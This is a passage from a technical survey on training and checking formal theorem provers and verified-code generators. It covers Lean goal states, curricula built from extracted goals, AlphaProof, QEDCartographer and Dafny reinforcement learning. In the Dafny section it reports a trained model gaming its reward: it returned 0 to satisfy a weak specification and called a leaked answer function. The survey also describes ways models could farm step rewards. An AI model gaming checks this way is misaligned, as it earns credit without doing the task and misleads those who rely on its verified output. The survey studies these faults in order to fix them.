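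Ji and colleagues' training added 5.3 points to the Kimina model but only 1 point to the stronger 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve at all. They attribute this to a shortage of theorems that a strong model proves only some of the time.

Step rewards should be most useful on theorems that a model never proves, where the outcome reward is always 0. The experiments barely test this case. Ji and colleagues selected theorems that their model had proved in one to four of eight attempts. Kim and Yun took theirs from a collection of finished proofs and don't report separate results for the groups in which all four attempts failed. In those groups, the only rewards are −0.05 for an accepted step and −0.10 for a failed one.

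## Remaining goals as new training problems

When every attempt at a theorem fails, an outcome reward teaches the model nothing and step rewards teach it little. The alternative is to give the model easier theorems, and failed attempts are full of them. A program can turn each goal that Lean lists into a separate theorem. In the running example, the goal left after `constructor` and the first `exact hp` becomes:

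```
theorem demo_rest (p q : Prop) (hp : p) : p ∨ q := by
  sorry
```

The tactic `extract_goal` writes out such a theorem from an open goal.

The new theorem is usually easier than the original because part of the proof is already done. In the earlier example of a 30-step proof and a policy that is right on 80% of steps, the chance of success rises from one in 800 at the start to one in 87 with 20 steps left and one in 9 with 10 left. A single hard theorem can therefore supply a series of problems, some of which the model can already solve occasionally.

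Human proofs also contain such series. Kripner and Straka extracted 92,927 proof trees from Mathlib, and each branch of a tree proves its own smaller goal. But a goal from an unfinished attempt comes with no proof and may be unprovable. For example, the theorem extracted after the mistaken `right` would be that p implies q.

### Expert iteration and the statement curriculum

Most provers train by some form of expert iteration, which OpenAI used for its early Lean prover. The model attempts to prove a set of statements, is retrained on the accepted proofs, and then tries again. This method needs statements but not their proofs, and it stalls when all the remaining statements are too hard for the model.

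OpenAI's statement curriculum, which raised the best miniF2F score from 29.3% to 41.2%, relied on people to collect the easier statements. When a theorem was too hard, OpenAI saw no obvious way for the prover to generate easier statements itself.

In its proof of an inequality from the 1990 IMO longlist, the prover stated that 0 ≤ (c + a)(c + a), proved this and used it in the next step. An intermediate claim like this is a small theorem that could serve as a new training problem, and later systems produce many such claims.

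### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof sketches

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, divide the work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, is good at planning proofs but bad at writing complete ones in Lean. A 7-billion-parameter prover fills in the details at much lower cost. For each theorem, the process has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 works through the problem in words and writes a sketch in Lean. The sketch is a series of `have` statements, each ending in `sorry`.
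2. The small prover tries to prove each of these claims as a separate theorem.
3. If it proves them all, a program replaces each `sorry` with the matching proof, which gives a complete proof of the original theorem.
4. The program joins this proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in words, and the result becomes a training example.

A sketch for a simple theorem could look like this:

```
theorem demo4 (x : ℝ) (hx : 1 < x) : 1 < x ^ 4 := by
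  have h1 : 1 < x ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 1 < (x ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h3 : x ^ 4 = (x ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry
  rw [h3]
  exact h2
```

The last two lines derive the theorem from the claims, so only the three gaps remain. Ren and colleagues kept the examples in which the small prover had failed on the whole theorem but proved every claim. This left only a few hundred examples, but each contained a proof that the small prover couldn't find unaided.

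The claims also become training problems themselves, in two forms. For h2 these are:

```
theorem h2_alone (x : ℝ) (hx : 1 < x) :
    1 < (x ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry

theorem h2_with_h1 (x : ℝ) (hx : 1 < x) (h1 : 1 < x ^ 2) :
    1 < (x ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry
```

The version with h1 is the goal that Lean would report at the second `sorry`. It is easier because the prover only has to square a number given as greater than 1. Without h1, the prover has to find that intermediate step itself. When completing a sketch, the small prover works on the version with the earlier claims. Expert iteration uses both versions, so the model practices each claim after the first at two levels of difficulty.

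Ren and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first on the collected proofs and then by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. During reinforcement learning, the model often planned lemmas in words and then wrote a proof with a different structure. They therefore added a consistency reward early in training, which penalized proofs that left out any of the planned `have` claims. They write that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures for it in the main text. The reward can also penalize a good proof that does not need a planned lemma, which may be one reason to use it only early on.

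The finished model had these results:

| Test set | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test | 32 | 82.4% |
| miniF2F test | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| ProofNet test | 1,024 | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 49 of 658 |

Planning in words accounts for a good part of this. Without it, the same model solved 73.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, although its answers were also about a ninth as long.

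DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems during training. The finished large model tried the remaining 24 with 8,192 attempts each and solved only two. The 90.2% figure shows that sketching can help a weak prover solve most of the problems it practises on, but it doesn't measure how well the skill transfers to new problems, because the validation problems were part of the curriculum. The main experiments also don't include a model trained without the extracted claims, so the claims' contribution to the improvement is unknown.

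The PutnamBench figure is also slightly uncertain, because *Goedel-Prover-V2* lists 47 solved problems instead of 49. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 13 problems that the large one missed, often using two library facts about the sizes of sets that the large model never used. Ren and colleagues call this a skill discovered by reinforcement learning. They ran everything on Lean 4.9.0, which left some errors unreported according to an unconfirmed account, so these 13 proofs are worth rechecking on a newer version.

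### Problems from failed attempts

DeepSeek's method needs a general model to propose the claims, whereas *Goedel-Prover-V2* takes them from the prover's own failed attempts. When the prover fails on a hard theorem, a program runs `extract_goal` on the unsolved states in the attempt and adds the resulting theorems to the next round of training. A failed attempt may still have divided the theorem sensibly.

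Some of these states are dead ends, so the program also adds the negation of each theorem. For the state after `right`, the pair is:

```
theorem stuck (p q : Prop) (hp : p) : q := by sorry

theorem stuck_negated : ¬ ∀ (p q : Prop), p → q := by sorry
```

`stuck` is false. `stuck_negated` is the true claim that not every statement p implies every statement q, and one counterexample, such as a true p and a false q, proves it. The negation must cover the hypotheses and variables as well as the conclusion, because changing only the conclusion from q to "not q" would produce another false theorem.

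In Lean's usual logic, either a statement or its negation is true, so each pair contains one true theorem, though it may be too hard for the model to prove. A statement gets a label only after the prover proves it or its negation, which avoids the labelling errors of critics that learn from failed searches.

To produce problems in larger quantities, *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses a language model that works with whole problems in words. The model first tries to solve a problem, then writes easier ones if the prover failed on it and harder ones if the prover succeeded. Another model translates the new problems into Lean. A language model then filters out those that look trivial or false, and the negations of the false ones are added to the training set. The filter saves a lot of computation but mistakenly discards some good problems.

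Translation is a weak point of this method. People checked a sample of the unsolved problems in an existing dataset and found that over 80% were mistranslated. A problem that no prover can solve is therefore more likely to be faulty than hard. The translation model built for Goedel-Prover-V2 correctly translated 228 of 300 competition problems, while an earlier model from the Kimina project correctly translated 161.

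The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 84.6% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, slightly more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But the developers also trained it to correct its own errors, averaged the parameters of several versions, and started from proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written. The main text doesn't report the effect of the new problems separately.

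They measured how well extracted goals help repair proofs. Their program extracts the unsolved goal from a failed proof, has the prover work on it alone, and puts the solution back, rather than rewriting the proof. This solved 1 to 2 percentage points more of miniF2F with the same amount of computation.

### Splitting claims again

A claim in a sketch may still be too hard to prove, in which case it needs its own sketch. The system in *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) repeats this splitting up to five levels deep. It combines a specialized prover with a general model, which is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version.

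1. The prover makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they fail, the general model looks up related theorems in Mathlib, writes a proof in words and turns it into a Lean sketch.
3. The general model restates each claim as a separate theorem and rewrites the sketch to use these theorems. Lean checks that the proof would be complete if they were all proved.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each claim. If they fail, the general model judges whether the claim is true and correctly stated. A faulty claim sends the system back to write a new sketch.
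5. If the claim seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it. If that fails too, the claim goes through step 2 as a theorem in its own right.

Hilbert's general model restates the claims, and Lean checks their syntax. Varambally and colleagues found this more reliable than reading the claims from Lean's goal states, and it also lets the model drop irrelevant hypotheses.

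With Goedel-Prover-V2 as its prover, Hilbert solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems. It solved 75% without splitting and 98.4% with two levels of splitting. This comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because the version without it made only four attempts per problem, while Hilbert used more than 20 million tokens on the hardest one. A fairer baseline is the 92.2% that the same prover reached alone with 8,192 attempts.

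Splitting a theorem into smaller claims works only if the claims are good. On PutnamBench, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 88 with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b, about as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 solves alone. So far Hilbert has been used only to find proofs, and Varambally and colleagues propose training new models on its output next.

More recent general models seem to find useful claims without any such training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system that revises its whole proof plan when part of it fails. With no fine-tuning, the system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam exam and 10 of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

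### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

AlphaProof splits theorems into goals during its search, but its training problems are translated from ordinary language rather than taken from those goals. According to Hubert and colleagues, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about a million problems into Lean, each in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning that used the statements.

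AlphaProof helped train the translator. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand. For problems with a human translation, the translator wrote its own, and AlphaProof, using little compute, tried to prove the two equivalent. If it succeeded, the translator's version and reasoning became a new training example. This helped increase the number of examples from about 7,000 to 70,000.

Many of the 80 million statements are still wrong translations. They are useful anyway, because a mistranslated problem is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random, with equal odds, which of the two AlphaProof should attempt. It favours some statements over others, depending on their record:

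| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| "Interesting": new, tried fewer than 8 times, or solved only some of the time | 1.0 |
| Undecided: still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved: 12 successes in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

If these weights apply to individual statements, ten million undecided ones get as many attempts as one million interesting ones. Most of the effort therefore goes to statements at the limit of AlphaProof's ability. As the network improves, that limit moves and the weights adjust, so nobody has to grade the problems by hand.

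AlphaProof also adapts the search budget for each statement, starting at 250 simulations and multiplying by 1.17 for each recent failure, up to a limit of 16,000. The budget is about 880 simulations after 8 failures and reaches the limit after 27. Easy statements therefore use little computation, and hard ones get a more thorough search before AlphaProof has used too much on them.

### Training on variants of one problem

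To prepare AlphaProof's test-time training on a hard theorem, a Gemini model reads examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, then writes variants of the target. These include special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, analogous problems and imagined steps of a proof. A program adds more variants by systematically changing the target's hypotheses and conclusion. The most promising variants, such as those whose text is close to the target's, are used to generate further variants, for up to 15 rounds.

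The result is hundreds of thousands of different statements for one theorem. Lean checks that each is well formed, but nobody checks whether it is true. A copy of the AlphaProof network then trains on the target and its variants by the same method as before, except that the search budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failed attempt. AlphaProof stops working on the variants once it has proved the target.

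Test-time training raised the share of past IMO problems solved by 14.6 percentage points over a 12-hour search, but used 1,000 times as much computation. If search had kept gaining about 1.2 points per doubling of computation, as it did up to 12 hours, the same increase in computation would have added about 12 points. Test-time training therefore looks only a little better than longer search, though the gains from search may well have levelled off before that point.

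Neither of AlphaProof's curricula takes its problems from the goals left in an attempt. AlphaProof still learns from goal states, because each proof or disproof it finds supplies pairs of a state and the next tactic. The systems differ in where their problems come from:

| Source of problems | Taken from goals in an attempt? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement curriculum | no, people collected whole statements |
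| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | yes, from the gaps in a sketch |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, failed attempts | yes, from Lean's goal states |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, language model | no, new whole problems |
| Hilbert (no training) | yes, but a language model restates them |
| AlphaProof, main training | no, translated whole problems |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | no, whole variants of the target |

### False, uneven and trivial claims

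Lean accepts a sketch even if one of its claims is false, because `sorry` closes any goal. In the running example, a model could "prove" the goal "p or q" like this:

```
have h : q := by sorry
right
exact h
```

The sketch is valid, but no proof can fill the gap. Less obvious cases are common. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so `a - b + b = a` looks true but fails when a is 2 and b is 3. Varambally and colleagues list this behaviour and missing hypotheses among the usual faults.

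A false claim can also do harm as a hypothesis of a later claim, because the prover may be able to derive a contradiction and prove the later claim from that. Such a proof is correct, but the prover learns nothing from it about the original theorem. DeepSeek avoids this risk in the version of each claim that leaves out the earlier claims.

A disproof identifies a false claim with certainty, but finding one can take as much search as finding a proof. Asking a language model to judge the claim takes little compute, but its judgement is sometimes wrong. Hilbert tries the small prover before asking for a judgement, since four attempts take little compute and a proof would show that the claim is true. Disproof also can't catch statements whose hypotheses contradict each other, because these are true and often easy to prove. To find them, a program would have to look for a proof of `False` from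 the hypotheses alone.

In other sketches, all the claims are true but one of them contains nearly all the difficulty. Take the 30-step theorem again, and suppose that the policy starts each claim afresh after a mistake. The average number of attempts depends heavily on where the sketch divides the proof:

| Steps in each claim | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|
| 30 (no split) | 808 |
| 28, 1 and 1 | 520 |
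| 10, 10 and 10 | 28 |

Both splits leave three goals, so the number of goals doesn't distinguish them. In the most uneven split, one claim restates the theorem, and AlphaProof Nexus often produced such claims. Splitting the hard claim again, as Hilbert does, helps only if the next sketch divides it more evenly.

The one-step claims in the uneven split are also poor training problems. In the earlier sketch, h3 says that x⁴ = (x²)², which the tactic `ring` proves immediately. If the model proves such a claim in all 32 attempts, every attempt gets the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. In expert iteration, training on thousands of such proofs would mostly teach the model what it already knows.

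Developers therefore select problems by success rate. In reinforcement learning, *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses only problems that the model sometimes solves, but in no more than 75% of its attempts. This excludes trivial and false claims without anyone having to tell false claims from hard ones, but it also excludes true claims that the model has not yet proved. AlphaProof keeps such claims in its curriculum at a tenth of the normal weight and increases their search budget after each failure.

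## Proofs about software

Outside mathematics, the nearest use of goal states is in software. An engineer states what a program should do as a theorem, and the proof covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese et al., 2025) cites a study of C compilers that found bugs in every compiler tested, except in the formally verified parts of CompCert. But writing such proofs takes a lot of work; CompCert's are eight times as long as its code.

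### A program property and its goals

This small Lean program puts a number into a sorted list, in front of the first element that is at least as large:

```
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys
```

Here `y :: ys` is a list with first element y and remaining elements ys. One property the program should have is that the list grows by exactly one element:

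```
theorem place_length (x : Nat) (l : List Nat) :
    (place x l).length = l.length + 1
```

The proof goes by induction on the list. In the case of a non-empty list, the tactic `split` separates the two branches of the program's `if`, and Lean reports two goals (tidied slightly here):

```
ih : (place x ys).length = ys.length + 1
h : x ≤ y
⊢ (x :: y :: ys).length = (y :: ys).length + 1

ih : (place x ys).length = ys.length + 1
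h : ¬x ≤ y
⊢ (y :: place x ys).length = (y :: ys).length + 1
```

Each goal covers one path through the program, and its hypotheses include the condition for taking that path. The hypothesis `ih` is that the property holds for the shorter list.

A prover can treat these goals like any others, but the goals of a real project mention functions such as `place` that exist nowhere else, so the model can't have memorized facts about them. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests models on theorems from large Lean projects, where the proofs depend on each project's own definitions and lemmas.

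### QEDCartographer's estimate of remaining work

QEDCartographer is a step-by-step prover for Rocq. It keeps the policy of an earlier prover, Proverbot9001, and adds a value estimate learned by reinforcement learning.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues decided against hand-made rewards for intermediate steps because a model could collect them without advancing the proof. It could run `exfalso` to get a reward for simpler goals, or avoid a penalty for errors by repeating `simpl`, a simplification tactic that doesn't fail even when there is nothing to simplify. TacticZero, an earlier prover, used hand-tuned rewards and restricted the model to nine tactics.

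QEDCartographer instead gives each goal a value between 0 and 1, defined by the goals that the best tactic leaves:

V(g) = max over tactics of γ × V(g₁) × V(g₂) × … × V(gₙ)

γ is a constant below 1, say 0.9. A tactic that closes the goal leaves nothing to multiply, so the goal's value is 0.9. A goal that needs five tactics has the value 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If a tactic leaves both of these goals, their product is 0.53, which is 0.9⁶, and six is the total number of tactics they need. HyperTree Proof Search also multiplies values, but its values are probabilities. Here the multiplication adds up steps.

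The formula needs no separate reward, and a model can't farm it. Proving 1 = 1 on the way, as in the earlier farming example, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or 81% of the original goal's value, so the detour never looks like the best move. A tactic that changes nothing is worth 0.9 × V. If a goal allows only such tactics, then V = 0.9 × V, so V must be 0.

Training starts from human proofs, which supply a step count for every goal. The program then explores from one step before the end of a human proof, then from two steps before the end, and so on. Whenever it finds a shorter proof of a goal, it lowers the stored step count. If every tactic the policy proposes for a goal produces an error, the goal gets the value 0, as in HyperTree Proof Search. The final training set had 15,005 goals, all with human proofs of three to five steps.

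During a search, QEDCartographer ranks each partial proof by the number of tactics so far plus the estimated number still needed. This method, called A* search, favours short proofs. Take the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. In Rocq this needs induction, because the definition of addition works through the first number. The policy gives `intros`, which just names the variable, 52%, and `induction n` 21%. Proverbot9001 follows `intros`, after which the policy never proposes induction, and in the paper's example it runs out of time. QEDCartographer also tries `intros` first, with an estimated total of 4.0 steps. But the best continuation raises the estimate to 6.1, so the search switches to `induction n`, estimated at 6.0, and completes the proof:

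```
induction n.
reflexivity.
simpl.
congruence.
```

The main test used CoqGym, a collection of 68,501 theorems from 124 Rocq projects, including compilers and distributed systems. With a limit of 512 search steps per theorem, QEDCartographer proved 2,445 test theorems, about 8% more than the 2,259 Proverbot9001 proved. Without the limit, Proverbot9001 proved 2,400.

The paper's headline figures are 21.4% for QEDCartographer and 19.8% for Proverbot9001, but the first doesn't match the paper's counts. QEDCartographer proved 2,445 of the 12,161 test theorems, which is 20.1%. The 21.4% figure matches the 2,603 theorems that at least one of the two tools proved.

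On the 2,174 theorems that both tools proved within the limit, QEDCartographer's proofs averaged 5.86 tactics, 26% fewer than the other tool's 7.87. Its proof was shorter for 1,477 of these theorems and longer for 35. Its search also took 27% fewer steps, though each step can take slightly longer because A* jumps between branches more often.

A smaller experiment on CompCert better isolates the effect of the value estimate. The same best-first search proved 22% more theorems when it ranked states by the learned values than when it ranked them by the policy's probabilities. The estimate evidently helps, even though the search can still try only the tactics that the policy generates.

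### What Dafny and Verus report

Many verified programs use tools that hide the goals. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus adds specifications to Rust. The user writes a precondition, which states what the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what the result must satisfy. The tool turns the program into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. Here is a Dafny program that doubles a number by repeated addition:

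```
method Double(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == 2 * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
  {
    r := r + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it with an error that the postcondition could not be proved. It knows nothing about a loop's results beyond the invariants, the facts that the user claims hold on every pass. In Lean's notation, the condition that fails is roughly this:

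```
n i r : Nat
h1 : i ≤ n
h2 : ¬i < n
⊢ r = 2 * n
```

In this form, it is easy to see that the proof lacks a hypothesis about r. Adding `invariant r == 2 * i` repairs the proof. But Dafny's ordinary error message omits the hypotheses and gives only the failed condition and its location.

Dafny still provides some step-level information because it checks every invariant and assertion separately, so a model can add assertions and find out which ones pass. These results are less reliable than goal states. After an assertion fails, Dafny assumes it is true and continues, so later successes may depend on an unproved claim. A true assertion may also fail because the solver needs a hint. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Dafny had enough information to show that two lists had the same length and the same elements, but didn't conclude that the lists were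 equal until the proof included extra assertions.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, shows that a model mostly writes annotations to guide the solver in Dafny and Verus, but writes tactics in Lean. Some tools translate the solver's result into more useful feedback. Tan describes ExVerus, which turns a failed Verus proof into a concrete counterexample for the model to learn from, something a Lean goal doesn't include.

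Language models still do better with the less informative tools, because the solver does much of the proving. On Vericoding, a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, Tan reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The Dafny figure counts a task as solved if any tested model solved it. The best single model in Tan's summary, Claude Opus 4.1, verified 67.5%.

### Reinforcement learning on Dafny's verdicts

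Tan trained models to write Dafny programs from a description and a formal specification. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 618 problems. It wrote eight programs for each problem, and a variant of GRPO compared their rewards. The reward was 1 if a program verified with its specification unchanged, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because of the partial credit, this means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. But Tan looked at five problems whose outputs the system had logged and found that the model was often avoiding the task. The specification of one problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the result not be negative:

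```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model returned 0. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny was right to accept both programs. The reward's checks for cheating couldn't catch them because they tested for altered specifications, and the model hadn't altered either one.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all the Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and leaked answers. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. The same training on these tasks started at an average reward of 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter had removed many of the easy rewards, which left the model with too few successes to learn from.

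A further run gave the model Dafny's error messages and up to four attempts per problem, with a lower reward for later successes. This raised the share of held-out problems solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's abstract compares this result with the previous run's 9.7%, but the new model had 30 billion parameters and more attempts, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the feedback.

Judging by the logs, the model seems to have learned little about repair. Of 90 successful episodes on held-out problems, 87 succeeded at the first attempt and only 3 after an error. In the training logs, more than half of the episodes that began with a failure later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits. In one of the rare repairs, the model strengthened a loop invariant until it implied the postcondition.

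Tan's experiments in Lean used goal states to guide a search without further training. The program splits a theorem into smaller claims, and a model called the proof reviser uses the open goals and errors to decide whether to continue, split again or give up. On 26 tasks that a baseline prover had failed to solve, the program solved 18 (69.2%), compared with 12 (46.2%) for plain rounds of repair. Results on theorems from a real cryptography library remained weak.

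### Specifications that a wrong program satisfies

The cowbell specification is an obvious mistake, but even a familiar task is easy to specify badly. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list and writes the postcondition that every element is at most as large as the ones after it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
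{
  b := [];
}
```

This program discards its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it, because an empty list contains no two elements in the wrong order. Requiring the output to have the same length isn't enough either, since a list of zeros would satisfy that. The specification also needs to state that the output contains the same elements the same number of times:

```
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
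```

Goal states can't show the omission. In Lean, the goal for the wrong program would be to prove that the empty list is sorted, and one tactic would close it. Every step of the proof would be valid, and the prover would receive the full outcome reward.

Silva and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Their tool shows that a specification is weak by making small changes to the program, keeping the versions that still verify, and finding an input on which one of them gives a different result. It shows that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove that any two permitted outputs for the same input are equal.

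Of 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. One program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification, which the benchmark had labelled strong, only requires the result to be a non-negative number. With a single rung at height 463 and a reach of 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

A weak specification is sometimes all an engineer needs, for example when any route between two towns will do. A strong specification can also be wrong, such as one that demands descending order when the user wanted ascending. But when a model is rewarded for any program that verifies, it can satisfy a weak specification with a useless program and still earn the reward.

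Experts also leave gaps in their specifications. Silva and colleagues report that the specification for IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

Models that write their own specifications may leave out any requirement on the program's output. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code for simple Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right. The method's prompt hadn't asked for a postcondition, so the main fault is presenting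 the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

Their own system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or translations could have caused some of these failures, but many probably come from specifications that left out part of the task.

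Benchmarks differ in how much of this problem they test. According to a comparison in *P³* (2026), some supply the program and its specification and require the model to write only the proof, some require the program as well, and a few require the program, specification and proof. VeriContest, a Rust benchmark from 2026, is the most useful of those described here for judging specifications because it tests them directly. It turns a model's postcondition into a small program, runs that program on right and wrong answers, and fails the postcondition if it accepts a wrong one.

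The scores are far lower than those in mathematics. On VeriContest's 687 LeetCode problems, Vempaty and colleagues cite single-attempt, end-to-end success rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7. Their own system, which uses Opus 4.7 with several rounds of repair, reached 7.79%. Newer models may do better, but even a model that solves nearly all of PutnamBench is given the theorems to prove there, whereas in this task it has to write them itself.

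### Bugs that Leanstral found

A model's guess at a specification can still be useful for finding bugs. Mistral AI built a pipeline that translates Rust code into Lean and has Leanstral 1.5 infer properties the code should satisfy. Leanstral makes four attempts to prove each property and, if they all fail, four attempts to prove its negation. A proof of the negation establishes that the translated code violates the property.

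The pipeline flagged 47 violated properties across 57 open-source repositories. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub. The other 36 were false alarms, presumably mostly because Leanstral had incorrectly inferred what the code was meant to do. Mistral AI doesn't report how many bugs the pipeline missed.

One of the bugs was in varinteger, a library for storing integers compactly. A function that recovers a number's sign adds 1 to its input. If the input is the largest 64-bit number, the sum overflows, which crashes the program in Rust's debug mode and silently produces a wrong value in release mode. Random testing would be unlikely to try that one input out of 2⁶⁴, but a proof has to cover every input.

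## Checking steps of reasoning in ordinary language

Most of the reasoning that people want to check is in ordinary language, where no program lists what remains to be shown. Goal states work as supervision in Lean because of four conditions:

1. Someone fixes the claim in advance. The theorem is in the file before the proof starts, so a prover can't succeed by proving something else.
2. The state contains everything relevant, in writing. Lean stores every hypothesis and the exact statement to prove.
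3. A program computes the exact effect of each step. Lean runs the tactic and works out which goals it leaves.
4. A program can recognize when the work is complete, because no goals remain and the kernel accepts the proof.

Without these conditions, a model has no exact report to learn from. They don't ensure that a step is good, though, since an accepted step can still lead to a dead end.

### Four kinds of reasoning

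A school word problem comes close to meeting all four conditions. In an example from *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the task is to find the original price. The question states what to find, but the solver has to supply the claim that the answer is $36. The reader must also know that "60% off" means paying 40% of the original price. Once someone has written the problem as 14.40 = 0.4 × price, a program can check the answer.

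An informal proof has a fixed claim, but its author doesn't write out the proof state after each step. For example, a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even might begin, "Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b + 1," without saying that a and b are integers or listing what remains to be shown. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), written proofs normally leave out routine algebra and elementary deductions, and readers infer from context what kind of object each symbol stands for. A referee therefore has to reconstruct the state after each sentence and decide whether the argument is finished.

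Legal arguments are even further from meeting the conditions. Suppose a lease lets the landlord keep the deposit only for damage beyond ordinary wear, and the tenant argues that scratches on the floor are ordinary wear. The claim is fairly clear, but the parties may dispute the facts, and no program can compute whether a scratch counts as wear. New evidence, such as a photograph of the tenant dragging a piano across the floor, can also overturn a conclusion that seemed settled. In Lean, by contrast, adding a hypothesis never invalidates a finished proof.

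Plans of action pose another problem because their steps change the world. Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new server overnight. The planner can only predict what each step will do, and may not know the exact state of the old server. In the morning, a program can confirm that every record arrived, but not that the move harmed nobody, unless someone has listed in advance what could go wrong, such as an emergency ward losing access at 3 a.m. A planner also can't always go back to an earlier state the way a search program can in Lean.

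| Case | Claim fixed in advance | State fully written out | Exact effect of each step | Completion recognizable by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| School word problem | mostly | mostly | yes, once it is an equation | yes |
| Informal proof | yes | no | no, readers work it out | no, a referee decides |
| Legal argument | mostly | no | no, a judge decides | no |
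| Plan of action | partly | no | no, only a prediction | only for the parts that someone specified |

Researchers have mostly worked on the first two kinds of informal reasoning. They translate the text into a formal language, train a checker on formal examples, or replace the proof assistant with a model that grades proofs.

### Translating each step

Safe, the system that Liu and colleagues built, checks a model's solution after the model has written it:

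1. A language model splits the solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean theorem. The facts that the step relies on become hypotheses, and its result becomes the statement to prove. GPT-4o can also answer that a step needs no check.
3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem.
4. The step gets one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.
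5. A very small neural network reads the sequence of labels, without the text, and estimates whether the solution is right.

For the last step of the shirt problem, the translation looks like this (with shorter names):

```
theorem shirt (sale price : ℝ)
    (h1 : sale = 14.40)
    (h2 : sale = 0.4 * price) :
    price = 36 := by sorry
```

The translation supplies the written state that the English solution lacks. But h2, which Lean assumes without checking, now contains the part of the problem that a pupil is most likely to get wrong. A pupil might think that "60% off" means paying 60% and answer $24. If the translator makes the same mistake, h2 will contain 0.6 instead of 0.4, and Lean will accept a proof that the price was $24.

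In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote five solutions to each problem and Safe picked one, using its own score together with that of an ordinary learned step checker. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results were:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| A single solution, no choice | 49.1% |
| Lean labels alone | 55.1% |
| Best learned checker alone | 58.1% |
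| Two learned checkers combined | 59.6% |
| Safe (Lean labels and a learned checker) | 60.0% |
| Perfect choice among the five | 70.8% |

The labels clearly contain information, since the small network gained six points without reading the solutions. But the fair comparison for Safe is with two learned checkers combined, which it beats by 0.4 points, or two problems. The advantage was 2.3 points when the solutions came from DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe takes four to eight times as many model calls to check a step as a learned checker does.

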